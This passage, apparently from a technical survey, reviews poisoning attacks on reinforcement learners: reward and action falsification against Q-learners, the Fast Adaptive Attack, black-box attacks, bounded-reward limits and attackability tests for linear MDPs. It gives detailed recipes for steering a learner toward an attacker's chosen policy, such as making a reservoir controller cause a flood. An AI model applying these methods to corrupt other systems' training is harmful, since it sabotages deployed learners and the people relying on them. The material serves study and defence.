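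In a one-round game, the other agent plays a or b, and the learner plays a, b or neither. The learner earns 1 for matching the other agent, r for playing neither, and 0 for a mismatch. Without an attack, the other agent always plays a, so the learner does too. The attacker can change only how the other agent plays, and wants playing neither to be the learner's best action by a margin of at least m. If the other agent plays a with probability q, the learner earns q on average from a and 1 − q from b. One of these is always at least 0.5, so the attack is possible only if r is at least 0.5 + m, and the other agent has to randomise. With r = 0.7 and m = 0.1, q must lie between 0.4 and 0.6. The smallest change is to q = 0.6, which lowers the probability of a by 0.4 and raises that of b by 0.4, for a total change of 0.8. An attacker who could change rewards would only have to raise r to 1 + m,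 whatever its original value.

Mohammadi and colleagues prove that, with many states, even deciding whether an attack exists is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for every case would also solve a large class of problems for which no fast method is known. Their proof converts 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, into an attack problem. Deciding is hard because the other agent's policy affects the learner's score both through the rewards in each state and through the time the learner spends there. If the other agent cannot influence the transitions and every state keeps being visited, the second effect disappears and the attacker can solve the problem efficiently.

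This suggests a method for the general case. The attacker computes the share of time the learner spends in each state under the other agent's current policy, treats those shares as fixed, and solves the resulting convex problem. Each action probability may change only slightly, by at most 0.01 in the main experiments, so that the shares stay roughly correct. The attacker then repeats the process. The method can fail to find an attack even when one exists.

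Mohammadi and colleagues tested this method on a two-agent version of the navigation task and on a warehouse where the learner orders stock and the attacker controls demand. Demand is usually random, and the target policy is to restock to seven items. The method found attacks with much lower cost than simple hand-written strategies. It also did better than a version that ignored cost and a version that took large steps. The large-step version was unreliable in the warehouse, where some states may never be visited. Attacks had a higher cost or became impossible to find as the margin grew, and when the other agent followed the attacker's policy only part of the time.

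For environments with continuous states, the researchers trained neural networks for both agents. The attacker's network learns to imitate the usual behaviour while making the target policy score nearly as well as the learner's best response. In the tests, the learner earns more the closer it gets to a goal, and the attacker tries to make it stop at a distance. The researchers trained five attackers for each setting, then five new learners against each attacker. When training gave enough weight to teaching the target policy, the trained attacker generally brought learners closer to it than simple strategies did, while departing less from the usual behaviour. For movement along a line, however, a strategy of going to the target position departed from the usual behaviour about as much as the trained attacker did. In the plane, an attacker trained against a learner with fixed random behaviour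 did about as well as one trained against a learner that kept improving.

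## Adaptive and non-adaptive reward poisoning of Q-learning

To attack learners during training, Rakhsha and colleagues used a single poisoned environment that did not depend on what the learner had learned. Zhang and colleagues consider an attacker who reads the learner's Q-table in every round and uses it to choose each reward change. They work out how large the changes must be for an attack to succeed, and how much sooner it succeeds when the attacker reads the table.

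### The setting and a chain of five states

The victim is an ε-greedy Q-learner. The attacker knows everything except future random draws and may change each reward by up to B in either direction.

The target policy can be partial. It may leave the learner's actions unrestricted in most states and may allow more than one action in the others, called target states. A round counts as off target if, in at least one target state, the action with the highest Q-value is not one the policy allows. An attack is feasible if the expected number of off-target rounds stays bounded however long the learner runs.

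The paper's running example is a row of five states with a goal at the right-hand end. In the other four, the learner can move left or right, but moving left from the leftmost state hits a wall and leaves the learner where it is. Each move gives a reward of -0.1, and reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The learner then starts again from the state next to the goal. The best policy is to move right everywhere. The attacker wants the learner to do that except in the leftmost state, where it should keep moving left into the wall.

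With a discount factor of 0.9, moving right from the leftmost state is worth 0.3851 and hitting the wall is worth 0.2466, so the attacker has to reverse a gap of 0.1385. In each of the other three states, the gap between the best action and the alternative is more than 0.29.

### How small a cap keeps the learner safe

The attacker can change its tactics at any time, so the learner's Q-table may never converge. Zhang and colleagues prove that the table still ends up in a narrow band around the true Q-values.

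1. Take any run of the learner under any attack. Imagine a second learner that goes through the same states and actions but always receives the genuine reward plus B.
2. Both start with the same table. At each update, the second learner receives a reward at least as large and takes its maximum over entries at least as high, so its entries never fall below the first learner's.
3. The second learner's rewards follow a fixed rule, so ordinary Q-learning theory applies and its table converges. Its limit is the true Q-values plus B + γB + γ²B + …, which is B/(1−γ).
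4. A third learner that always receives the genuine reward minus B gives the lower limit in the same way.

The poisoned Q-values therefore end up within B/(1−γ) of the true ones, which is ten times the cap B at γ = 0.9. The attacker can at most raise one action's Q-value by that much and lower another's by the same amount, so it cannot reverse a gap larger than 2B/(1−γ).

Two thresholds follow, which the paper writes as Δ₁ and Δ₂. They appear here as B₁ and B₂ because they are values of the cap:

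B₁ = ½(1−γ) · (smallest gap, over all states, between the best and second-best action),

B₂ = ½(1−γ) · (largest gap, over all states, between the best action and the best action the attacker wants).

If the cap is below B₁, the learner eventually settles permanently on the true best policy. If the cap is below B₂, the learner's policy eventually differs from the target in at least one state in every round, though the attacker may still keep it from the best policy. On the chain, the target differs from the best policy only in the leftmost state, which has the smallest gap, so both thresholds are 0.05 × 0.1385 ≈ 0.0069.

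These guarantees hold only in the limit, so an attacker with a tiny cap might keep the learner on target for a long time before it moves away. They also assume that the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often and that its learning rate shrinks in the standard way.

Zhang and colleagues suggest designing rewards with large gaps between good and bad actions. A given gap protects less when the learner looks further ahead, because small false rewards then add up over more steps. Raising the discount factor on the chain from 0.9 to 0.99 would lower the thresholds from 0.0069 to about 0.0005.

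### Attacks that ignore the learner's table

A non-adaptive attack changes the reward for a given action in a given state by the same amount every time. The learner therefore faces an ordinary environment with different rewards, and Q-learning converges to the best policy for that environment.

Zhang and colleagues construct one by choosing the final table first.

1. In every target state, raise the true Q-value of each wanted action by B/(1+γ) and lower that of every other action by the same amount. Leave the other states alone.
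2. Solve the Bellman equation backwards for the rewards that produce this table: R′(s, a) = Q′(s, a) − γ E[max_a′ Q′(s′, a′)].
3. Whenever the learner takes action a in state s, add the difference between R′(s, a) and the genuine mean reward.

Moving every Q-value by at most B/(1+γ) changes no reward by more than B, so no change exceeds the cap. Ma and colleagues used the same argument for a stored log.

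On the chain with a cap of 0.2, the entries in the leftmost state change by 0.105, so that hitting the wall is worth 0.352 and moving right is worth 0.280. To produce these values, the attacker raises the reward for hitting the wall from −0.1 to 0.035 and lowers the reward for moving right from −0.1 to −0.3.

The construction works if 2B/(1+γ) exceeds every gap the attacker has to reverse, which gives the third threshold:

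B₃ = ½(1+γ) · (largest gap between the best action and the best wanted action).

On the chain, B₃ is 0.95 × 0.1385 = 0.132. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues later recovered this threshold from a more general theorem.

B₃ is (1+γ)/(1−γ) times B₂, which is 19 times at γ = 0.9 and 199 times at γ = 0.99. For caps between B₂ and B₃, neither theorem determines whether an attack exists. The safety bound allows for an attacker who pushes one action to the top of its band and another to the bottom. A fixed change often cannot do this, because both actions may lead to the same states, whose values the attacker would have to raise for one action and lower for the other.

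Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals*, had already analysed fixed changes for a Q-learner that minimises costs instead of maximising rewards. They call such an attack stealthy because the learner never sees two different costs for the same action in the same state. They prove a limit of the same form as the band above. Their exact conditions for teaching a policy are linear, like those for a stored log.

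Their example is a reservoir with three water levels and a valve that the learner can open or shut. Opening it generates electricity, and the true best policy keeps it open when the reservoir is full. The attacker wants it shut then, which would cause a flood. With a discount factor of 0.8, the gap between the two actions at the full level is 35.32, so changes smaller than 0.2 × 35.32/2 = 3.532 cannot teach the attacker's policy. This limit uses the same formula as B₂, which Zhang and colleagues' theorem extends to attackers who vary their changes over time. The limit can be well below what an attacker needs. Under the exact conditions, the smallest sufficient cap for a fixed change in this example is about 17.66, five times as high.

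Huang and Zhu also show that the attacker need not falsify costs in every state. Suppose it wants the learner to shut the valve when the reservoir is full and open it at the two lower levels, but it can falsify costs only at the full level. It can report a very high cost for shutting the valve at the full level and an even higher one for opening it. The learner then opens the valve at the lower levels to keep the reservoir from filling, whatever the true costs at those levels.

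By the same conditions, a fixed change on the chain needs a cap of at least about 0.103, while Zhang and colleagues' construction needs 0.132. They point out that an attack with the smallest possible changes gains nothing from a larger cap, whereas their construction uses the whole cap to widen the target's lead. They do not determine which attack is faster.

### Why a fixed change can be slow

The learner has to try the actions in the leftmost state before it can learn to prefer the wall there, but the attack also rewards it for moving right everywhere else. Once it learns to move right, it moves left only when exploring, with probability 0.05 per round if ε is 0.1.

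Zhang and colleagues set up a recursion for the time a learner following the target policy needs to reach the leftmost state. On average, the learner needs 20 rounds to get one step left of its starting state, 420 to get two steps left and 8,040 to get three steps left, where it reaches the leftmost state of the five-state chain. One more state would raise the average to about 153,000 rounds, and each further state would multiply it by roughly 19.

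The general bound for the non-adaptive attack is that the number of rounds off target is at most of order L⁵, where the covering number L bounds how long the learner may take to try every action in every state. With ε-greedy exploration, L can grow exponentially with the number of states.

### The Fast Adaptive Attack

An attacker who reads the table can lead the learner to the states it needs to visit. The Fast Adaptive Attack has three parts.

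The basic attack greedily corrects the learner's Q-values. When the learner takes a wanted action, the attacker adds just enough reward to rank that action above the unwanted ones after the update. When the learner takes an unwanted action, the attacker subtracts just enough to rank it below the best wanted one. If the Q-table already has the right order, the attacker does nothing. A learner with |A| actions needs at most |A|/(1−ε) visits to a state, on average, to learn the wanted action there.

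Applying this correction towards the target policy from the start would fail on the chain, as the fixed change does, because the learner would learn to move right and seldom reach the wall. The attacker therefore teaches one target state at a time and uses a temporary policy to get the learner there. This policy takes the quickest route to that state while keeping the target action in every state already taught, so the learner never unlearns those actions.

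The attack also teaches the target states in order of their distance from the start, farthest first, because a distant state does not lie on the quickest route to a nearer one. On the chain, the attacker first teaches the learner to move left everywhere, so that it reaches the wall and learns to stay there. It then teaches "move right" in the next state along, and so on back to the start. In the opposite order, the first states taught would turn the learner back before it reached the wall, and a learner that never explored would never get there.

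For k target states, |S| states in all and episodes of at most H rounds, the expected number of rounds off target is at most

k·|S|·|A|·H/(1−ε) + |A|/(1−ε) · (|A|/ε)^k · D_ε.

Here D_ε is the longest expected travel time between any two states when the learner takes the quickest route but still explores at rate ε. The first term covers episodes in which the learner visits a state where it has yet to learn the temporary policy. The second covers travel, which can be slow because a state already taught may send the learner the wrong way. In the worst case, the learner can get past such a state only by exploring, which multiplies the travel time by |A|/ε. With k target states, the travel time can be multiplied by this factor k times.

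The bound is polynomial in the number of states only if the number of target states, k, grows no faster than log |S|, travel between states is quick, as it is in grid worlds, and the cap is large enough that it never restricts the corrections. This last condition defines the fourth threshold, B₄. Zhang and colleagues have no formula for B₄, but they found by simulation that it is 1 on the chain.

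B₄ depends heavily on the learning rate α because adding to the reward changes the updated Q-table entry by only α times the amount added. To change an entry by a given amount in one update, the attacker must therefore add that amount divided by α. A change of 0.1385 requires adding about 0.15 at α = 0.9, the rate used in all the chain and grid experiments, and about 14 at α = 0.01.

The four thresholds compare as follows.

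| Threshold | On the chain | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| B₁ | 0.0069 | Below it, the learner ends up with the true best policy |
| B₂ | 0.0069 | Below it, no attack can hold the learner on target |
| B₃ | 0.132 | Above it, the non-adaptive construction leaves the learner off target for a finite expected number of rounds |
| B₄ | 1 | Above it, the bound for the Fast Adaptive Attack holds |

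### Results on chains and a grid

Zhang and colleagues ran each attack on the five-state chain 1,000 times for 100,000 rounds. The learner explored with ε = 0.1 and started with an all-zero Q-table. Their non-adaptive attack, with a cap of 0.2, left the learner off target for 9,430 rounds on average. A learner following the target policy needs 8,040 rounds to reach the wall, so most of the delay probably comes from waiting for chance visits. The Fast Adaptive Attack, with a cap of 1, left the learner off target for 30.4 rounds.

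The caps differ by a factor of five, so comparing the two figures does not isolate the benefit of reading the table. For a fairer comparison, the researchers trained one neural network to find the best non-adaptive attack it could and another to refine the Fast Adaptive Attack, at caps of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1. A larger cap improved the non-adaptive attack only slightly. The refined adaptive attack needed 13 rounds at a cap of 1. The minimum is four, since four states start with tied entries and each round changes one entry. The adaptive attack's advantage shrank quickly as the cap fell and disappeared at 0.1.

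Zhang and colleagues conclude that the thresholds are not tight, because every attack kept the learner on target for most of the run even with a cap of 0.1. A non-adaptive attack could not do this indefinitely. The cap is just below the 0.103 that a fixed change needs to make the wall the best choice, so the learner would eventually settle on moving right.

The researchers then varied the length of the chain from 3 to 12 states, with a cap of 2. The number of rounds needed by the best non-adaptive attack they found rose roughly exponentially with the number of states, while the number needed by both adaptive attacks rose linearly. The theorem does not explain that linear growth, because the attacker has a preference in every state except the goal. The number of target states therefore grows as fast as the chain, and the condition on k fails. With four target states, the second term of the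 bound is more than 350,000 times D_ε, compared with 30.4 rounds observed.

In a 10×10 grid, the learner starts from a fixed position and loses 0.1 for each move until it reaches a goal. The experiment used two target policies, each a path of target states in which the desired action in one state leads to the next. In the smaller policy, the path began at the state farthest from the learner's starting position. Once the attacker had taught that state, the learner walked to the next one by itself, and refining the attack brought little improvement. The larger policy extended the path so that the farthest state lay in its middle. There the Fast Adaptive Attack took about 1,000 rounds, and the refined version took about 500. Teaching the farthest state first is therefore safe but not always fastest.

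### The attack as a control problem one level up

One refinement treats the attacker as a reinforcement learner too. Zhang (2021), in *Adversarial Learning in Sequential Decisionmaking*, explains why attacks on stored data and on running learners call for different mathematics. An offline attacker solves an optimisation problem that contains the learner's own optimisation problem. Each change by an online attacker alters what the learner does next, so the attack is an optimal control problem in which the learner is the system being controlled.

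The attacker's own Markov decision process works as follows.

- **State:** the victim's current state, action, next state and genuine reward, together with its entire Q-table.
- **Action:** a change to the reward of at most B in either direction.
- **Transition:** the victim updates its table with the altered reward, then takes its next action, and the environment responds.
- **Penalty:** for each target state, the amount by which the best unwanted action leads the best wanted one, plus a small margin, or zero if this is negative.

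The penalty replaces a count of rounds off target, because with a count the attacker gets no credit for progress until the agent has learned the target action in every target state. The researchers solved the problem with TD3, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm for actions that can take any value in a range. The 13-round result on the chain came after training for 5,000 episodes of 1,000 rounds each, which in a real attack would require an accurate simulation of the victim.

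When trained from scratch, TD3 never taught the victim all the target actions on chains of 6 and 12 states or on either grid target. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its exploration caused this. TD3 explores by adding random noise to its actions, and random changes to rewards rarely lead a victim to a few remote target states, so the attacker learned to control only the states that the victim often visited anyway. When TD3 instead learned a correction to add to the Fast Adaptive Attack, the victim was already reaching every target state, so training could focus on making the attack faster.

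Later work on games also treats a Q-learner's value estimates as the state of a system that others can steer. In *Strategizing against Q-learners*, Arslantas, Yuceel and Sayin (2024) study players who know that their opponent is a Q-learner and manipulate it in this way. Q-values are continuous, so there are infinitely many states, and the paper divides their range into a finite number of cells to make the problem solvable. *Omniscient Attacker in Stochastic Security Games with Interdependent Nodes* (2025) applies a similar method to an attacker and a defender of a network, but approximates the attacker's value function instead. In both papers, the manipulator influences the learner through its own moves in the game and doesn't falsify rewards.

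The attacker's problem is much smaller if the victim has stopped learning. In *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the victim's policy is fixed, so the attacker has no Q-table to track and needs only constant memory. The problem grows when the victim is a deep network, because its internal state includes all its weights. Zhang and colleagues ran one test on such a learner, and *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) considers attackers who cannot see the network at all.

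### Do non-adaptive attacks have to be slow?

The abstract of Zhang and colleagues' paper states that non-adaptive attacks "require exponential steps". The proofs establish less than this.

The L⁵ bound is an upper bound on the time one particular non-adaptive attack takes. That attack may finish much sooner, and another non-adaptive attack may be faster. The bound is loose even for this attack, because Zhang and colleagues chose a learning rate that was convenient for the proof instead of the one with the best known convergence rate.

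The proof that the learner takes exponentially long to reach the wall assumes the learner already follows the target policy. Most off-target rounds come earlier, while its policy is still changing and it may move further left. Proving the claim would require showing that every fixed change to the rewards makes the learner settle on moving right before it has learned what to do at the wall. The paper does not prove such a lower bound.

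That leaves the simulation, in which the best non-adaptive attack found did become exponentially slower on longer chains, but the growth was far milder than the visiting times suggest. The cost cannot exceed 100,000 in a run of 100,000 rounds, so if it rises at a steady exponential rate between 3 and 12 states, each added state can multiply it by at most about 3.6. Each added state multiplies the time to reach the wall under the target policy by 19.

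The search also favored the adaptive attacker, which started from a hand-made attack that already worked. The non-adaptive attacker had only TD3, which had failed to find a good adaptive attack from scratch, so its failure to find a fast non-adaptive one is weak evidence that none exists. One candidate attack would make most rewards negative. Because the Q-table starts at zero, actions the learner had not yet tried would then look better than those it had, and the learner might explore its way to the wall without help. Whether such an attack would avoid exponential growth is an open question.

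The adaptive half of the claim needs its conditions as well. Zhang, Bharti and colleagues (2020), in *The Sample Complexity of Teaching-by-Reinforcement on Q-Learning*, asked how quickly a teacher can instil a policy if it reads the Q-table and can set any reward. If it could also move the learner to any state at will, S(A − 1) steps would suffice in the worst case, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. When the teacher controls only the rewards, the worst case is of order

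S·A·H · (1 / (p_min(1−ε)))^D,

where H is the length of an episode, D is the number of moves needed to reach the most remote state, and p_min is the smallest non-zero transition probability. They prove a nearly matching lower bound with an environment shaped like a peacock. The learner has to walk along a neck of D states to reach a fan of target states at the end. Any wrong move, or a bad draw from the environment, sends it to a dead end until the episode is over.

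With D = 20, ε = 0.1 and p_min = 0.5, the last factor is about 8.6 million. The attacker cannot avoid it, however closely it tracks the Q-table, because it cannot choose where the environment sends the learner. This is consistent with the bound for the Fast Adaptive Attack, since D_ε in that bound grows just as quickly on the peacock. The attack is therefore fast only where the learner can move between states quickly.

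The same study's NavTeach algorithm does not require the number of target states to be small. It still teaches one state at a time along temporary routes, but it orders the states so that no later route passes through one already taught. This removes the factor (|A|/ε)^k. On a chain of 12 states with ε = 0.1, that factor is about 2 × 10¹⁴, while the corresponding factor for NavTeach is below 2, which agrees much better with the linear growth in the simulations. Finding the shortest teaching sequence for a given environment is still NP-hard.

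NavTeach still needs a large cap, because its analysis assumes that a single reward can always move an action to the top or bottom of the learner's ranking. Bharti et al. leave open how long teaching takes when rewards must lie between 0 and 1, as clicks do.

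## Proofs about unknown environments and tasks that resist poisoning

The attacks on Q-learning assume that the attacker knows every reward and transition probability in advance. A seller who posts fake reviews to climb an online shop's rankings does not know these, and usually does not know the ranking algorithm either. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* uses this seller as an example and presents an attack, U2, in which the learners gather the missing information.

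### Making learners explore for the attacker

U2 attacks a sequence of L learners that take turns in the same environment for T steps each, such as personal assistants that each adapt to a different user. It assumes that each learner takes clearly inferior actions on only o(T) steps and, with high probability, finds a policy within some distance α of the best, though the attacker does not need to know α. It also assumes that every policy visits every state some of the time. The attack cost adds the size of the reward change at each step to a fixed penalty λ if the learner is off target, and averages this over all steps of all learners.

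In the first phase, the attacker replaces every reward with the result of a fair coin toss, 0 or 1, and records the real rewards and next states. All actions now have the same mean reward, so no policy is better than another, but the learner still has to explore.

1. Suppose the learner hardly ever tries action a in state s.
2. Imagine two other environments that differ from this one only in that action. In one, the action pays slightly more and every near-best policy uses it. In the other, it pays slightly less and no near-best policy uses it.
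3. With so few trials, the learner's data look almost the same in all three environments, so it settles on much the same policies in each.
4. Those policies are wrong in one of the two imagined environments, which contradicts the learner's guarantee.

A more accurate learner has to explore more, and halving α quadruples the guaranteed number of trials. The guarantee can still be small. Suppose a learner finds a policy within 0.01 of the best with a failure rate of 0.01%, and every policy that takes action a in state s spends at least a tenth of its time there. The guarantee is then five trials at 90% confidence.

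After each learner, the attacker works out which environments are consistent with the data so far. In the second phase, it attacks the remaining learners with the white-box formula of Rakhsha and colleagues, which lowers the reward of each non-target action by its advantage over the target action plus an allowance for the margin. The attacker doesn't know the true values, so it uses the highest plausible value for the non-target action and the lowest plausible values for the target action and for the time spent in the state. This makes the reduction large enough in every plausible environment.

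The attacker moves to the second phase once it can guarantee that no cut exceeds the white-box cut by more than a chosen amount m. With probability at least 1 − 4p, the average cost per step is then at most

(k₀/L) · (R_max + σ√(2 log(2k₀T/p)) + 1 + λ) + (c_max + λ + m) · N_off/T.

Here k₀ bounds the number of learners used for exploration, R_max is the largest absolute mean reward, c_max is the largest white-box cut, and N_off bounds the number of inferior actions each learner takes. The white-box attack has the same second term without m. Since k₀ grows only as log L, the first term goes to zero as more learners arrive, and the second goes to zero as T grows.

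The constants are large. With four states, two actions, a discount factor of 0.9, noise of size 1, rewards that span 1, a thousand learners, m = 0.1 and p = 0.05, the attacker cannot stop exploring until it has seen every action in every state about 1.6 billion times. If each learner supplied only the five guaranteed trials, the attacker would need hundreds of millions of learners, but real learners would probably explore much more.

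### Attacking a single learner

U2 cannot attack a single learner, because it uses the first learner to explore. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that U2's total cost also contains a term of order T log L, since the attacker overwrites every reward of the exploring learners. Their own attack works on one learner, which runs for T episodes of H steps each and does not discount rewards.

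The saving comes from not learning the transitions at all. When the learner takes a non-target action at step h, the attacker replaces its reward with

r_low − ε − (H − h) · (R_high − R_low),

where r_low is a lower confidence limit on the target action's mean reward in that state, and R_high and R_low are the highest and lowest confidence limits for any action anywhere. The last term covers the worst case, in which the learner's action leads to the best rewards for the rest of the episode and the target's action leads to the worst. Even then the target is better by ε. If the learner's regret is of order √T, the total change is also of order √T, ignoring logarithms.

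The proof applies the learner's regret guarantee to rewards that change as the attacker's estimates improve, but the guarantee is for a fixed environment. U2 avoids this problem because it fixes its reward cuts before the second phase begins. The single-learner attack also uses extreme false rewards. With ten steps per episode and mean rewards ranging from 0 to 1, it gives a non-target action at the first step a reward about 9 below the target's, so it needs a learner that accepts any number as a reward.

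### Changing actions instead of rewards

Liu and Lai (2021), in *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning*, consider an attacker who can replace the learner's chosen action with another. The learner then attributes the resulting reward and next state to the action it chose. In a self-driving car, for example, the attacker might alter the signal that sets the braking force. The attack cost is the number of actions changed.

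Liu and Lai's attack leaves the target's actions alone. When the learner chooses anything else, the attacker substitutes the worst action available, meaning the one with the lowest value if the learner follows the target policy afterwards. They use this method instead of swapping the best action with the target's action. Swapping also makes the learner prefer the target, but the attacker has to change nearly every action, and the learner still earns as much as before because the best action is the one carried out.

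Suppose that a news site has three articles with click rates of 0.10, 0.04 and 0.01, and an attacker wants the site to show the second. Whenever the site tries to show the first, the attacker shows the third instead, so the site records a click rate of 0.01 for the first. This would fail if the target were the third article, because the attacker would have nothing worse to show. Liu and Lai therefore assume that the target's action is never the worst one in any state at any step. If Δ_min is the smallest difference in value between the target's action and the worst one, the expected number of changed actions is at most the learner's regret divided by Δ_min.

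An attacker who does not know the environment has to find the worst actions by trial. Liu and Lai's black-box attack, LCB-H, estimates the value of taking each action and then following the target policy. It substitutes the action with the lowest lower confidence limit, the reverse of the UCB rule. Because these estimates need episodes in which the remaining actions follow the target policy, the attacker substitutes a bad action only one time in H and the target policy's action otherwise.

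It corrects for the missing cases by weighting each such substitution by H/(H − 1). The product of these weights over an episode never exceeds e, about 2.7, so no single episode can distort the estimate much. With probability at least 1 − 4p, the attack cost is at most

(H/Δ_min) · (R(T) + 2H²√(R(T)·log(1/p))) + 307·S·A·H⁴·log(2SAT/p) / Δ_min²,

where T counts steps, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and R(T) bounds the learner's dynamic regret. Dynamic regret compares the learner with the best policy in each episode separately. Liu and Lai need this stronger guarantee because the attacker's substitutions, and so the environment that the learner faces, change from one episode to the next. For UCB-H, a Q-learning algorithm with a UCB-style bonus, they prove a logarithmic bound without the extra assumption.

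They tested the attack on a ring of ten states with five actions and ten steps per episode, against UCB-H and two similar learners. Across one billion episodes, the attack cost grew with log T and nearly matched that of an attacker who knew the environment. The bound is far too loose to predict these results, since with Δ_min = 0.1 and p = 0.05 its second term alone is about 4.7 × 10¹¹, or 47 times the number of steps in the simulation.

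*Provably Efficient Action-Manipulation Attack Against Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the method to actions that take any value in a range. The attacker then accepts any action in a set instead of a single action, and a larger set is easier for the learner to hit. *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments* (Li and Zhang, 2024) lets the attacker poison both rewards and transitions, and searches for a good attack using gradients estimated from samples.

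### When rewards have a fixed range

Some rewards are bounded, such as clicks, which can only be 0 or 1. Rangi and colleagues prove that with bounded rewards, an attacker can fail even when they know everything about the environment. The proof assumes that every reward, true or poisoned, lies between 0 and 1, and that the attacker leaves the target policy's actions alone, as Rakhsha and colleagues' online attack does.

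Their counterexample has two states and episodes of two steps. The learner can stay or move to the other state.

| State | Reward for staying | Reward for moving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1 |

The attacker wants the learner to stay in whichever state it is in. Starting from state 1, this target policy earns 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Another policy moves to state 2 and then stays there. The attacker can lower the reward for moving to 0 but no further, and cannot change the 0.6 reward for staying in state 2, because staying there is a target action. The other policy therefore earns at least 0.6, so the attacker cannot make the target policy the best.

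Changing the learner's actions also fails on the same example. When the learner tries to move from state 1, the attacker can let it move, for a total of 1.6, or make it stay, for a total of 0.5, so the attacker can at best make moving tie with staying. This agrees with Liu and Lai's result, which excludes cases like this one, where staying is the worst action in both states at the first step.

If rewards had no lower limit, a false reward of −0.2 for moving from state 1 would be enough, since −0.2 + 0.6 is less than 0.5. An attacker who altered rewards in every episode could also succeed, for instance by raising the reward for staying in state 1.

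An attacker who changes both rewards and actions can teach any target policy whose actions all have a positive mean reward. Whenever the learner picks a non-target action, the attacker substitutes the target action and reports a reward of 0. All actions in a state then appear to have the same transitions, and only the target action appears to give any reward. In the example, moving from state 1 seems to earn 0 + 0.25, which is 0.25 less than staying. The attacker doesn't need to know the environment, because it only has to recognise its own target actions.

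Each time the learner departs from the target, it loses at least the smallest mean reward of any target action, so the number of departures is at most the regret divided by that reward. For a learner with regret of order √T, the total change and the number of changed actions are both of order √T, ignoring logarithms. Both increase when the target's actions have low mean rewards. For example, a target article with a click rate of 0.04 allows up to 25 departures for each unit of regret.

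Rangi and colleagues show that no attack can improve on this rate against every such learner. They point to BARBAR-RL, which Chen, Du and Jamieson built to withstand corruption. Its regret is of order √T + C², where C is the total corruption. If C grows more slowly than √T, the regret grows more slowly than T, so the learner still does well in the genuine environment. This lower bound depends on a specially designed learner, so attacks on other learners may need less corruption.

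### Linear Markov decision processes

The counterexample shows that some targets are out of reach, but not how to recognise them. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues give a test for linear Markov decision processes. In these, each action in each state has a vector φ(s, a) of d features, with length at most 1, and at every step h

r_h(s, a) = φ(s, a)·θ_h, and

P_h(s′ | s, a) = Σ_i φ_i(s, a) · P_h⁽ⁱ⁾(s′).

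The vector θ_h has length at most √d, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The distribution over next states is a mixture of d basic distributions, weighted by the features of the state and action. The Q-values of any policy are therefore also linear in the features. The tabular setting is the special case in which each state-action pair has its own feature, and a linear bandit is the case H = 1.

Shared features can protect a task from poisoning, as they can in linear bandits. If the target action's features in some state are the average of two other actions' features, its transitions are the average of theirs, and so its Q-value is too.

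To test a target policy π†, the attacker looks for false reward vectors θ†_1, …, θ†_H that give it the largest margin:

maximise ε subject to

1. Q†_h(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q†_h(s, a) + ε, for every action a other than π†(s);
2. φ(s, π†(s))·θ†_h = φ(s, π†(s))·θ_h;
3. the length of θ†_h is at most √d.

Here Q† is the value of an action under the false rewards if the learner follows the target policy afterwards. The first two constraints apply at every step h, in every state that the target policy has a positive chance of visiting at that step. Q† depends linearly on the false reward vectors, so the problem is convex and standard software can solve it.

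The first constraint makes the target's action better than every other action by at least ε in each state on the target's path. As in linear bandits, the second and third constraints leave the target's own rewards unchanged and keep the false rewards on the same scale as the genuine ones.

The second constraint is looser than the rule in the two-state counterexample because it does not protect target actions in states that the target never visits. If every episode began in state 1, a learner that always stayed would never see state 2. The attacker could then report a reward of 0 for staying in state 2, and moving would earn nothing. The target resists the attack only if episodes can also begin in state 2.

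Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues state that their test covers this counterexample, with a best margin of 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. That figure requires false rewards between 0 and 1, which the third constraint does not enforce. With four state-action pairs, d is 4 and each vector may have a length of up to 2. This allows a false reward of −1 for moving from state 1, which makes the best margin positive. For a site that records clicks, the attacker therefore has to replace the third constraint with the true limits on rewards.

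### If the best margin is positive

The target is attackable if, for every no-regret learner, some attack with total change o(T) makes the learner follow the target in all but o(T) episodes. The theorem is that the target is attackable if and only if the best margin, ε*, is positive. The proof that a positive margin is enough resembles the oracle attack on bandits.

1. The attacker solves the program. It reports φ(s, a)·θ†_h whenever the learner picks a non-target action or is in a state that the target never visits, and otherwise leaves the reward alone.
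2. By the second constraint, the untouched rewards are the ones that θ† would give. The learner therefore faces a single fixed environment.
3. In that environment, leaving the target's path loses at least ε*, so a no-regret learner does so in at most regret/ε* episodes.
4. Each change is at most 1 + √d, and there are at most H of them per episode. The total is at most H(1 + √d) · regret/ε*, which is o(T).

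The third step has a gap because Q† measures the value of departing once and then returning to the target policy, but a learner need not return. Suppose leaving the path leads to a state where the target policy would earn nothing and another action earns 1. The program assigns the departure no value, although a learner that takes the other action gains from it. An attacker can close this gap by also lowering the rewards for other actions in states off the path, but this may not be possible if those actions share features with the target policy's actions.

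### If it is negative

To prove that a target is not attackable, it is enough to show that one no-regret learner resists the attack. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues use LSVI-UCB, the counterpart of LinUCB for tasks with many steps. It works backwards from the last step, fits the Q-values by regression with a penalty on long weight vectors, and adds the same kind of bonus as LinUCB.

1. Suppose that an attack with total change o(T) succeeds. The learner then visits every state and action on the target's path a number of times proportional to T.
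2. Spread over so many observations, the false changes average out to nothing, and so do the noise and the bonuses. The learner's Q-values along the path approach the genuine ones.
3. In late episodes the learner still chooses the target's actions, so it must rate them at least as highly as every alternative, up to an error that shrinks to zero.
4. The learner's Q-values are linear in the features, so it is possible to work back from them to a reward vector for each step. These vectors agree with the genuine rewards on the target's path and give the target a margin of at least 0.
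5. They are therefore a solution of the program with a non-negative margin, which is impossible if ε* is negative.

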